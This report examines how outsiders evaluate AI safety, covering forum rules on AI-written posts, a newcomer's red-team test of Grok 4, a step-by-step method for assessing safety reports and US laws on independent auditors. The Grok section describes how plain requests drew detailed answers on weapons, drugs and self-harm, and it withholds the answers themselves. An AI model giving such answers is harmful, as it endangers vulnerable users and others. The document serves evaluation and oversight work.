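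### LessWrong's rules

First-time writers on LessWrong may not submit any AI-generated text. Moderators review their posts before publication, using language models to help check for spam and AI writing.

LessWrong also publishes a list of what it rejects, which lets outsiders judge both the posts and the moderators. In a 2025 copy of the *Moderation Log*, seven of the ten rejected posts shown had broken the rule against AI-written or heavily AI-assisted work. Moderators had marked two others as difficult to evaluate, "with potential yellow flags". Several of the ten proposed new ways to structure or assess an AI's reasoning. One author stated at the top of a post that ChatGPT had only helped with editing and summarising and that the arguments were the author's own, but moderators still rejected it under the AI rule.

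The moderators extended the rules to established users in 2026. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they admit that they had enforced the old policy mostly consistently on newcomers and "very inconsistently" on everyone else. Authors must now put text that an AI wrote or substantially revised in a separate block that names the model. They don't have to label light AI editing, or research done with AI if they write the text themselves. Software rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI detector, and the moderators have lowered that threshold.

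They explain the policy by treating writing as testimony. A reader who asks why an author is so confident about a claim should get an answer from someone who believes it. If a model wrote the claim, the author may find on rereading that they don't believe it. This matters a great deal for a safety framework, because a company considering a proposed threshold needs a better explanation of where the number came from than that a model suggested it.

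Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the policy would cover some of his most popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up in his own style, and edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the four he had linked all scored zero on their detector. They also offered to check heavily edited posts before publication and exempt authors who stood behind every sentence.

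That was a sensible answer for Nanda, but it shows that the moderators apply a looser rule than the written one. A newcomer knows only the written rule and has no popular posts to cite.

### Labels on the Effective Altruism Forum and limits on arXiv

The Effective Altruism Forum labels AI-written posts instead of banning them. It first required authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people then added unnecessary disclosures, while others claimed to have substantially edited text that had little human work in it. Since 3 July 2026 the forum has used Pangram, a commercial detector, to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label on a draft before publishing and can dispute it with the moderators.

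The moderators say that Pangram has been remarkably accurate, but they don't give an error rate. They set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, a forum with 500 human-written posts a month would mislabel five of them. Wrongly rejecting a post automatically is worse than mislabeling it, especially if the writer doesn't know whom to ask about it.

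One commenter on the forum pointed out a more basic weakness, which is that someone can copy a model's faulty reasoning in their own words and get no label, while an author who has checked every claim gets one for letting the model draft the sentences. Another replied that readers can vote down bad research but can't tell whose words they are reading. Both are right, so the label helps readers who want to hear from a human but is nearly useless as a measure of accuracy.

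The preprint server arXiv hosts papers before peer review, but since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. A framework that argues for a policy and reports no new results could easily count as a position paper. Since January 2026, an institutional email address alone has also not been enough for a first submission to arXiv. Newcomers may now need an endorsement from an established author in the field, which is hard to get if they know nobody there. A report with original test results avoids the peer-review requirement but may still need an endorsement.

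### Do these rules shut out good outsiders?

People who write in a second language have the strongest case against the rules on AI-assisted writing. An AI model can make their English fluent, and readers may then take their ideas more seriously. A LessWrong user who relies on Claude to express thoughts clearly compared two of their comments in the same discussion. The comment written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one written without it had 1. Two comments are weak evidence, but the user's worry is understandable.

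AI reviewers make the problem worse. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote conference papers in different styles and found that three models preferred writing associated with native speakers. The preference ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the effect on scores was subtle. All three also gave lower scores when hedges were added to confident writing. An author who writes without help and is honest about uncertainty may therefore get a lower score from an automated reviewer, but may fail a forum's detector for AI-written text after using a model to smooth the prose.

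Critics on LessWrong also argued that the rules would drive away people who do good research with AI. One counted about a dozen manual rejections under the AI rule in six months and thought the forum could accept more posts. But software made most of the rejections, and the count left those out.

The moderators replied mainly by pointing to the list of rejected posts and asking whether the forum would be better with those posts on it. They added that they didn't trust authors to judge their own AI-assisted writing, because even experienced users had misjudged theirs. They do allow the help that second-language writers need most, such as corrections to individual sentences.

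This reply justifies some kind of filter, but it doesn't show that the filter seldom rejects good work. To measure how often it does, the moderators could have someone read a random sample of automatic rejections in full and publish the number of mistakes. The rejected SEED 4.1 post might have counted as a mistake, because its theory was weak but its experiment was worth reading.

Outsiders can improve their chances by writing the opening themselves in plain words, using a model only to correct grammar, and by starting with one result that a stranger can check. A second-language author could also post the original text beside the translation so readers can see whose ideas they are.

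### The Grok 4 test

In July 2025, a pseudonymous newcomer's test of Grok 4 passed LessWrong's screening. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released the model on 9 July without a system card. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), xAI and other developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments.

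The tester used Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July and published the results in their first post on the forum. A moderator later said that OpenAI's system had refused to process the post during the automatic check because it seemed to violate the company's usage policies, but the moderators published it anyway.

The tester used the simplest kind of manual red teaming, making direct requests to Grok with at most a weak excuse and avoiding role play, long build-ups and other tricks for getting round refusals. The requests concerned chemical and nuclear weapons, plague, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda and self-harm. In several cases Grok answered in detail even though the summary of its reasoning described the request as dangerous or illegal. The tester concluded that Grok had no meaningful safeguards.

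The post was right to leave out the full harmful answers, but it lacked other information that readers needed. It did not report how many times the tester made each request or how often Grok refused, and it had no results from another model given the same requests. No expert checked whether the instructions would work. The tester acknowledged that the test did not cover malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons, but still claimed that nothing would reasonably stop Grok from helping with such weapons.

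The tester updated the post as xAI responded. On 15 July they reported that the company had added basic keyword filters, which did not stop the methods in the post. The next day they spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff and disclosed more. Under the usual procedure for reporting a flaw, the tester would have contacted xAI before publishing.

### What commenters disputed

The commenters mostly argued about what the answers meant. One thought that people were confusing the risk of human extinction with "brand safety", which means avoiding embarrassing output. In this commenter's view, a system's danger depends mainly on how capable it is, and teaching it to refuse ugly requests does almost nothing to reduce that danger.

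Another commenter replied that failing to block such requests showed negligence compared with other companies, whatever the direct danger. A later comment strengthened this argument by pointing out that xAI had since said it relied on safeguards, not on any lack of ability, to keep Grok 4 from helping with biological and chemical weapons. If those safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at something it had chosen to depend on.

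They also disagreed about self-harm. One commenter doubted that the instructions in the post would seriously hurt anyone, while the tester worried about vulnerable users who could reach such material with almost no effort. The test had no evidence on either point because it recorded only what Grok wrote, not what users did with it.

During this discussion, the tester acknowledged that Grok had filters meant to catch these requests but said they worked poorly. This is a narrower and better claim than the post's "no meaningful safety guardrails whatsoever".

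### How the press used the test

Journalists relied mainly on people with well-known employers. Nolan's article in *Fortune* focused on the missing system card and did not mention the forum test. It quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called xAI's lack of documentation "reckless". xAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* used the test, but only near the end. It first quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Marks, who said that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Both men worked for competitors, and Barak said this had made him reluctant to comment. Readers could hold the two men accountable by name for their statements, but the detailed evidence was in the tester's post.

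Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Al-Sibai contrasted the anonymous test with this denial, but both could be true, because capability tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Nobody outside xAI could tell how good its tests had been, because it had published none of them.

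### What the model card claimed

xAI published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The company had sent the model thousands of harmful requests in six languages and reported an answer rate of 0.00. With added attempts to get round the safeguards, the rate was at most 0.01. xAI credited a refusal policy in the system prompt and described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

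These numbers do not contradict the July test, because they describe the version on sale in August. The card gives no comparable figures for the version the tester used. Another model graded the answers, and xAI did not report how often that model was wrong. A reported rate of 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%, or up to 14 harmful answers in 3,000. Stein-Perlman's successful request for sarin instructions is another reason for caution.

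According to the card, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% on the web on a test of practical virology problems, compared with 22% for human experts. These scores, which the forum test could not have provided, make weak safeguards more worrying.

### Why people could believe a stranger

The tester's name did not matter much, because anyone with a paid account could try similar requests within minutes. If Grok had refused them all, other users would soon have said so. The central claim also needed little evidence, since one detailed answer to a plain request shows that a safeguard can fail. Showing that it usually fails would require counting failures across many requests.

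People could check the original post only until xAI changed the filters. After that, a refusal no longer showed that the post had been wrong. Sharing a set of complete outputs privately with a trusted reviewer would have helped anyone who came to the post in August.

The test could not show how often Grok gave harmful answers, whether the instructions worked, whether Grok was worse than its competitors, or what xAI had done before the release. The tester suspected that the company had done little red teaming, but the safeguards could also have been bad because managers ignored careful tests.

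The tester could have closed two of these gaps with little effort by sending each request ten times to Grok and ten times to a rival model, and counting the refusals. If Grok had answered a request all ten times, its true answer rate for that request would probably have been above 74%.

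## Assessing an independent safety document step by step

Anyone with an account could check the Grok 4 post by repeating its requests. Most safety documents are harder to check, and the person relying on one may be a school's IT manager or a grants officer with a day to spare. Several bodies have published standards that this person can use. Most assume the evaluator works with the developer or has a professional team, so the assessor has to pick out the parts that apply to an author with an ordinary account.

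### Which standards fit a small project

Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1 in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise them roughly like this:

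- **Access:** evaluators can at least put any question they like to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Resources:** they have enough computing for repeated and exploratory tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Analytic autonomy:** they decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Transparency:** they explain their methods.

An uninvited author meets the autonomy condition more easily than METR often does, because no company has to approve the text and nobody else sets the deadline. Sufficient access is harder to get, because companies' usage policies and filters limit it. Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has that access. A small project can usefully explain how it stands on each condition, but it shouldn't call itself AEF-1 compliant just because its author was free to write anything.

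In July 2026, evaluation bodies from ten governments jointly issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for outside evaluators, including new ones with little money who run existing public tests. It recommends that they define what they are measuring before they start, check automatic graders against human judgements, and keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts. It also recommends that they record the model version, the provider and the version of their own code.

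These are good rules for any test report. But the guidance excludes red teaming, other tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. Most outside test reports in this field fall into one of these categories, so for a report on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), an assessor can use the guidance to judge the records but not the conclusions. The network also doesn't say which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first.

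A shorter list from another member of the network, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, suits a small project best. *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. A two-page report can include all five. For chemical and biological tests, an assessor can add questions from the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues, such as how the results informed a decision.

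The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, gives the industry's view in its August 2025 report on third-party assessments. The report describes three jobs for outsiders: confirming a developer's own tests, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. An uninvited author can do the second job and, with only public documents, part of the first. In the forum's account, developers choose when and how deeply to engage assessors, which leaves no obvious place for uninvited testers but isn't a reason to dismiss them.

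The forum's report is more useful on bad reasoning. It warns reviewers about treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, selecting only supportive results, using circular arguments, and assuming that attackers are less capable than they are. The forum was writing about developers' safety arguments, but the same mistakes occur in outsiders' reports.

The fifth standard is the least suited to a small project. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of the most advanced developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception by the company, which, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, would take years of continuous auditing with full access to internal information. AAL-1 describes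 the best current practice, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

All four AALs require non-public information, so an unaffiliated test has no AAL. Brundage and colleagues call assessments from public information and products "valuable but insufficient". An assessor shouldn't mark a small project down for lacking an AAL, but should be suspicious if it claims one.

### The procedure

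The steps below run roughly from least to most effort. An assessor who needs only a rough answer can stop early, as long as they then rely less on the document.

1. **Identify the exact claim.** Write it as a sentence that a test could contradict. "This chatbot is unsafe for teenagers because it gave extreme diet advice in 14 of 50 chats" combines a count, which the saved chats can confirm, with a judgement about teenagers, which they can't. Then work out whether the author claims that something can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, that it never happens, or that it has a particular cause. These claims need very different evidence, and authors often prove the first and put one of the others in the title.

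2. **Check the author, the interests and the date.** METR does part of this with a short label. In METR's *Evaluation reports*, each entry carries either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". An assessor can still use a report without a named author, as people did with the Grok 4 post, but can't take anything in it on trust, such as a statement that experts graded the answers. A missing date does more damage because the next step depends on it.

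3. **Check the product version and whether anyone still uses it.** The brand name alone isn't enough. The network's guidance warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, worries that research groups without money for API access will test older models that they can use for free. It offers a list called VERSIO-AI of what authors should disclose so that readers can reconstruct the tested configuration. An old model still matters to an organisation that runs it, so the assessor should compare the version in the report with the one they have. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true, and a reader can apply the same rule to a report that has no expiry date.

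4. **See whether the author's access could support the claim.** An ordinary account can show that a chatbot sometimes gives harmful answers, but not how the company tested it. The assessor should also ask what the author left out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes questions about runs on earlier model versions that nobody reported and about legal or strategic limits on publication. A lone author has no company lawyer to satisfy, but may still have run six tests and written up the most interesting two.

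5. **Recompute what you can.** This needs a calculator and perhaps half an hour. Work out each rate from its counts and add a confidence interval. Check that each percentage is possible, too. No whole number of successes out of 12 gives 71%, because eight is 67% and nine is 75%. Finally, compare any figures that seem to describe the same thing.

6. **Rerun a sample.** The Frontier Model Forum's report suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Start with the grading, if the author saved the answers. An assessor who regrades 20 random answers and agrees with the author every time can be fairly confident that the author misgraded fewer than about 14% of them. Then send a few of the successful prompts to the product again, five times each. If a prompt still works half the time, it will fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time.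 One changed answer proves little, since outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero. When the author has withheld dangerous prompts for good reason, ask to see some privately. Prompts that the assessor writes can test the claim but not the report.

7. **Look for the developer's reply.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving a developer a limited time to point out factual errors and narrow rights to redact, while the evaluator keeps control of the text. Its example is METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information without requiring approval of the text. An uninvited author holds no company secrets, so a chance to correct errors is enough. A useful reply contains a fact, such as that the author tested a version the company had already withdrawn. A statement that the company takes safety seriously shouldn't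 change the assessment, and neither should silence. If the company says it has fixed the fault, look for a second test.

8. **Decide how to use the document.** It can be a lead to follow, a reason to test, or evidence for a decision. The weakest step usually sets the limit.

### A safety evaluation of GPT-4o

The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, a Wyoming nonprofit founded in 2026, published a safety evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o in March of that year. A summary card on its website gives a refusal rate of 88%, jailbreak resistance of 71% and a bias score of 64%. The card also lists three findings, which are strong refusal of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, jailbreak vulnerabilities in 12 of 94 tested prompt patterns, and moderate gender bias in recommending careers in science and technology.

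The assessment below applies each step to the web page as it stood on 8 May 2026. The foundation says all its reports are freely available, so an assessor should ask for the full report before judging the research itself.

| Step | What the page gives |
|---|---|
| Claim | One count that a test could contradict (12 of 94) and three scores without definitions |
| Author, interests, date | The foundation's name, the month and a statement that it has no commercial affiliations; no individual author and no list of donors |
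| Version | "GPT-4o", without a version, settings or whether the tester used the app or the API |
| Access | Nothing, though an ordinary account would be enough to find jailbreaks |
| Figures to recompute | The 12 of 94; no counts behind the scores |
| Material for a rerun | No prompts, answers or description of the grader |
| Developer's reply | None |

The recomputation shows that 12 of the 94 patterns, or 12.8%, worked against GPT-4o, with a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 21%. GPT-4o therefore resisted 87% of the patterns, but its jailbreak resistance score is 71%, and this mismatch is the main problem. If that score were the share of the same 94 patterns that failed, 27 would have worked instead of 12.

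The score might count attempts instead of patterns, but that doesn't easily reconcile the figures. Suppose the tester tried every pattern equally often, and the 12 vulnerable patterns worked every time while the other 82 never did. Resistance would still be 87%. For it to fall to 71%, the other 82 patterns would have to work in at least 19% of attempts on average, and it would be strange to count none of them as vulnerabilities.

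Other explanations are possible. The tester may have made many more attempts with the patterns that worked, weighted the answers by how harmful they were, or calculated the score from a different set of prompts. One of the two figures may also be wrong. A one-sentence definition of "jailbreak resistance" would probably resolve the question.

The foundation seems to use a simpler definition elsewhere on the page. Its draft evaluation of models that accept images gives a "cross-modal safety" score of 51% and reports that instructions hidden in images got past the filters in 49% of attempts. Those figures add up to 100%, as they should if the score is the share of attacks that fail, but the equivalent figures for GPT-4o add up to about 84%.

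GPT-4o was also at least 19 months old when the foundation published, since METR dates its own report on the model to 7 August 2024. METR had already covered GPT-5 in August 2025. The evaluation could still matter to a business that had built a service on GPT-4o, which Naik could still test in April and May 2026, but it is poor evidence about OpenAI's newer models.

The foundation published a similar card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with scores of 94% for refusals and 83% for jailbreak resistance. This card also omits the model version, which matters because METR's list distinguishes the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a later one. The foundation calls the refusal rate the highest among the frontier models it evaluated, but the page shows only one other chatbot evaluation, of GPT-4o.

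The page doesn't give sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether Claude really did better. The difference between 88% and 94% could easily be chance with 100 requests per model, but that would be unlikely with 400. If both jailbreak scores came from the same 94 patterns, GPT-4o resisted 67 and Claude 78, and two equally resistant models would differ by that much about 6% of the time. The card also credits Claude's result to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, but testing the finished model can't show which part of its training made it refuse.

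An assessor can compare the finding about weapons with Naik's study from a few weeks later, in which requests about such weapons succeeded more often than any other kind. The two results may not conflict, since the prompts probably differed and GPT-4o may have done better than the average. But a business that relies on GPT-4o to refuse such requests has a reason to check whether it does.

The page has some smaller inconsistencies. It lists US tax-exempt status among the foundation's credentials, then describes the application as pending. It displays scores from one evaluation marked "Under Review" and another marked "Draft", which readers may take for finished results. These details suggest that nobody checked the page carefully, so an assessor has more reason to recompute the figures. They have no bearing on GPT-4o, and nothing suggests that the foundation is dishonest. As a new organisation,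 it may simply have built its website in a hurry.

For now, the page is a lead to follow up. An assessor could write to the foundation's contact address and ask which version it tested, how it calculated resistance, how many requests the 88% is based on, and whether it would privately share a few of the 12 patterns. Good answers could justify testing within a week.

### Three levels of use

| Use | What someone might do | Evidence needed |
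|---|---|---|
| A lead to follow | Read more, write to the author, watch for similar reports | A specific claim about a named product that somebody could check |
| A reason to test | Spend a week and some API fees on a test of their own product | A date, a version close to the one in use, an outline of the method, and counts that don't contradict each other |
| Evidence for a decision | Choose, restrict or withdraw a product, or cite the result in a policy | All of the above, plus saved answers, grading checked by people, access that fits the claim, a successful rerun by someone else, and a chance for the developer to reply |

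How strictly to apply the last row depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a teacher reports that the school's chatbot gave a pupil instructions for self-harm, and the IT manager gets the same answer on the second attempt. The school can reasonably suspend the chatbot that afternoon without waiting for a sample of 400 prompts or a reply from the company. If the failure turns out to be rare, the school has lost a few days' use of the chatbot. Switching off a content filter because an outside report found no failures is much riskier, and a test from an ordinary account can hardly ever justify it.

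The fault's severity also matters, but evaluators don't yet have a settled way to rate it. The foundation's 12 vulnerable patterns could have produced anything from rude jokes to weapons instructions. The Frontier Model Forum has released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Until that is known, an assessor should read some of the harmful answers before relying on a label such as "critical".

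A report can belong at different levels for different claims. Naik's study gives a company good reason to test both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini before choosing between them, but almost no reason to prefer Flash to Claude Opus 4.7.

Authors can help by stating the level themselves. METR notes in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody formally expected its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude to inform decisions about deployment. A small project could put a similar sentence under its title, such as "These results are a reason to test your own chatbot, but we do not recommend choosing a product based on our ranking."

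### Do checklists reward paperwork?

A checklist like this one can favour authors who are good at filling in forms. Anyone can use a language model to produce a version number, a confidence interval and a conflict-of-interest statement in minutes, whether or not the test was any good. But a careless-looking report of a real fault may fail the checklist. The Grok 4 post would have scored badly, yet xAI began adding filters within days.

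People who write standards for evaluators have the same worry. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and the Canadian department says that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. UK AISI lists the flexibility of report templates among the open questions from a discussion between members of the government network.

Above all, an assessor should not add the steps up into a score, because a report that has every disclosure but fails a rerun is worse than an anonymous post whose result anyone can reproduce. An assessor should also ask the author about a missing detail before counting it as a fault. By these standards, the Grok 4 post was worth following up as soon as it appeared. A reader who sent Grok one of the post's requests and got a detailed answer had enough evidence to keep Grok away from vulnerable users.

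This only works if assessors do the time-consuming steps. Many will check only the author, date and version, which takes ten minutes, and feel that they have assessed the document. To prevent the worst of this, anyone who has neither recomputed a figure nor repeated a test should treat the document as, at most, a reason to run tests. This rule is hard on good authors whose work nobody has time to rerun. They can help by publishing five prompts that are safe to share, with the exact settings and the answers they got, so that a stranger can repeat part of the test in ten minutes.

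## Official recognition of independent evaluators

Anyone can rely on a good test report, whoever wrote it. But several laws that US states passed in 2026 give official standing to particular evaluators that the state has approved or a developer has hired. Many of these laws and related proposals use the term *independent verification organization* (IVO) for a body that a public authority has licensed or designated to check AI systems.

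| Law | Status | What it sets up | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | State designation of IVOs | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Public registry of AI auditors | From 2029, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced models |
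| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Pilot with up to five IVOs | Nobody |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Assessments every six months by licensed IVOs | The largest developers, if Congress passes it |

The California and Illinois schemes were not yet running in December 2026.

### Becoming an IVO in California

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish how evaluators can apply for designation and what they must prove. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and documents that let the agency check the application. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the company it assesses.

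An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. The agency will also write procedures for withdrawing a designation for reasons such as false statements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

An individual could in principle qualify as an IVO under SB 813. An IVO must first be an "AI auditor", which the bill defines to include a person as well as a partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation. But an AI auditor works "on behalf of a third party", so the definition excludes someone who only tests products on their own initiative.

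The text is less clear about people who test models but don't audit companies. It defines AI auditors as people who work on audits of compliance with state law, but a later clause lets an IVO register without conducting such audits. The agency will probably have to decide whether a jailbreak specialist, for example, can apply.

Designation brings limited benefits. No company has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves earlier versions of the bill, which would have given companies much more legal protection. At first, certification by an approved body would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators then reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later dropped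 that too. Removing these protections helps people injured by a company that bought a lenient certificate, but it also gives companies less reason to pay for an IVO's work.

### Is the author of an uninvited test an auditor?

AB 1405 probably doesn't cover someone who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account and publishes the results uninvited. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines an AI auditor as an individual or business that assesses AI "on behalf of a third party", and this person isn't working for anyone else.

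The definition of a "covered AI audit" matters more than that of an AI auditor, because from 1 January 2029 no one may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering, whether or not they count as an AI auditor. A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. People who send prompts to a public chatbot and grade the answers aren't assessing internal controls, so they aren't conducting a covered AI audit.

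Dose Check, the invented two-person project whose governance statement appears earlier, is a harder case. The Eastvale Fund gave it money and asked for a test of health advice, so the pair may be assessing chatbots on the fund's behalf and might count as AI auditors. They wouldn't have to register, because they only grade answers about medicine doses. If a hospital hired them in 2029 to check whether its controls for a medical chatbot met a California law, they would have to register first.

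Scorecards come closer to counting as audits. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a rater who lists a company's broken promises is commenting on compliance with state law. But AB 1405 doesn't define "audit", and comparing two public documents falls far short of inspecting internal controls. The agency can clarify this by regulation. Until it does, authors should call their work a test or a review, not an audit.

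In 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, the bill covered only audits that a state statute required. The final definition has no such limit, so small consultancies that sell voluntary compliance checks will probably have to register too.

Auditors register without taking an exam, by giving the agency their contact details, the laws they audit against, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency will publish this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

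The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although they can charge a reasonable fee for the audit. They can't audit their own work or seek a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor can give a company a favourable report and then immediately ask it for a job.

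Some rules are harder on small auditors. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while employed by the company can't work on that audit for 12 months. A large firm can assign someone else, but a solo consultant has to turn down the job.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company but doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. Unregistered authors would be wise to disclose the same things.

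### Mandatory audits in Illinois and a pilot in Connecticut

Illinois goes further by requiring audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act and its internal controls. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each deviation. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

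Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, which is far more access than any unaffiliated author gets.

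CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticises the Act for having no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. This gives the developer a lot of freedom to decide who is competent. A small firm with real expertise also wouldn't need a licence to be hired, although a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars seems unlikely to choose a small firm.

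A compliance audit also checks something different from a product test. If a company sets a lax limit on dangerous behaviour and keeps to it, an auditor may correctly conclude that the company complied, even though someone testing the public product could find that it gives harmful answers. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, so an outsider who finds such a fault can report it but can't sue under the Act.

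The Illinois Act concerns catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It would almost certainly not cover a chatbot that gives poor medical advice in Kiswahili.

Connecticut's pilot covers a wider range of harms. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Companies have more reason to volunteer because those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" for civil cases. But the limit of five will exclude most small evaluators, however good they are.

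### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced by members of both parties in July 2026, would create a national licence for IVOs. Every six months, IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess whether the largest developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced, not enacted, in October 2026.

An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also license IVOs and override some state laws on AI governance. It would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits, except those over willful misconduct. An uninvited author who published the same finding as a licensed IVO would not have this protection, even though companies are more likely to sue or subpoena critics they didn't choose.

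### Can a consultancy of one do the work?

Kalkar and colleagues say that an IVO could be anything from an established firm to a one-person consultancy. Before each evaluation, even a one-person IVO would have to write down the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. A public oversight body would check the IVO's security, and evaluators could prove their skills in tests like those that forensic laboratories take.

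Besides technical skill, an evaluation might need interviewers, experts in the product's field, and people who know the community that uses it. One person is unlikely to have all these skills, so a one-person IVO would need a narrow subject or outside help. Dose Check already gets outside help by paying a pharmacist to grade answers.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that IVOs also work for organisations that use AI, which would give small evaluators a better chance. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside check. An expert in hiring could assess the screening system without being able to evaluate a developer's unreleased models. Most current laws and bills focus on the largest developers, so they create little demand for this kind of work.

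The same researchers don't want companies to pay their evaluators directly. Like Koivula and Tlaie, they propose paying evaluators from a common fund, without using taxpayers' money. If a company disputes a finding, the fund's administrator would choose another IVO to review it, paid from a protected reserve. California's ban on fees that depend on the result is a weaker safeguard, because an IVO may still hope the company will hire it again.

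They also propose an arbitration authority that could order a company to provide information. If evidence was still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't earn a pass by withholding documents.

Under this plan, the company and the oversight body would see the full findings, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Bodies that settle disputes would see the parts relevant to their case. If an evaluation drew on information from both a developer and a business that uses its model, each would get the findings about its own system without the other's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized results combined from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limits. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but readers can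 check much more when an unaffiliated author publishes every prompt and answer that is safe to release.

### Embedded evaluators and control over publication

Developers can also give evaluators standing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that under Anthropic's plan, these evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

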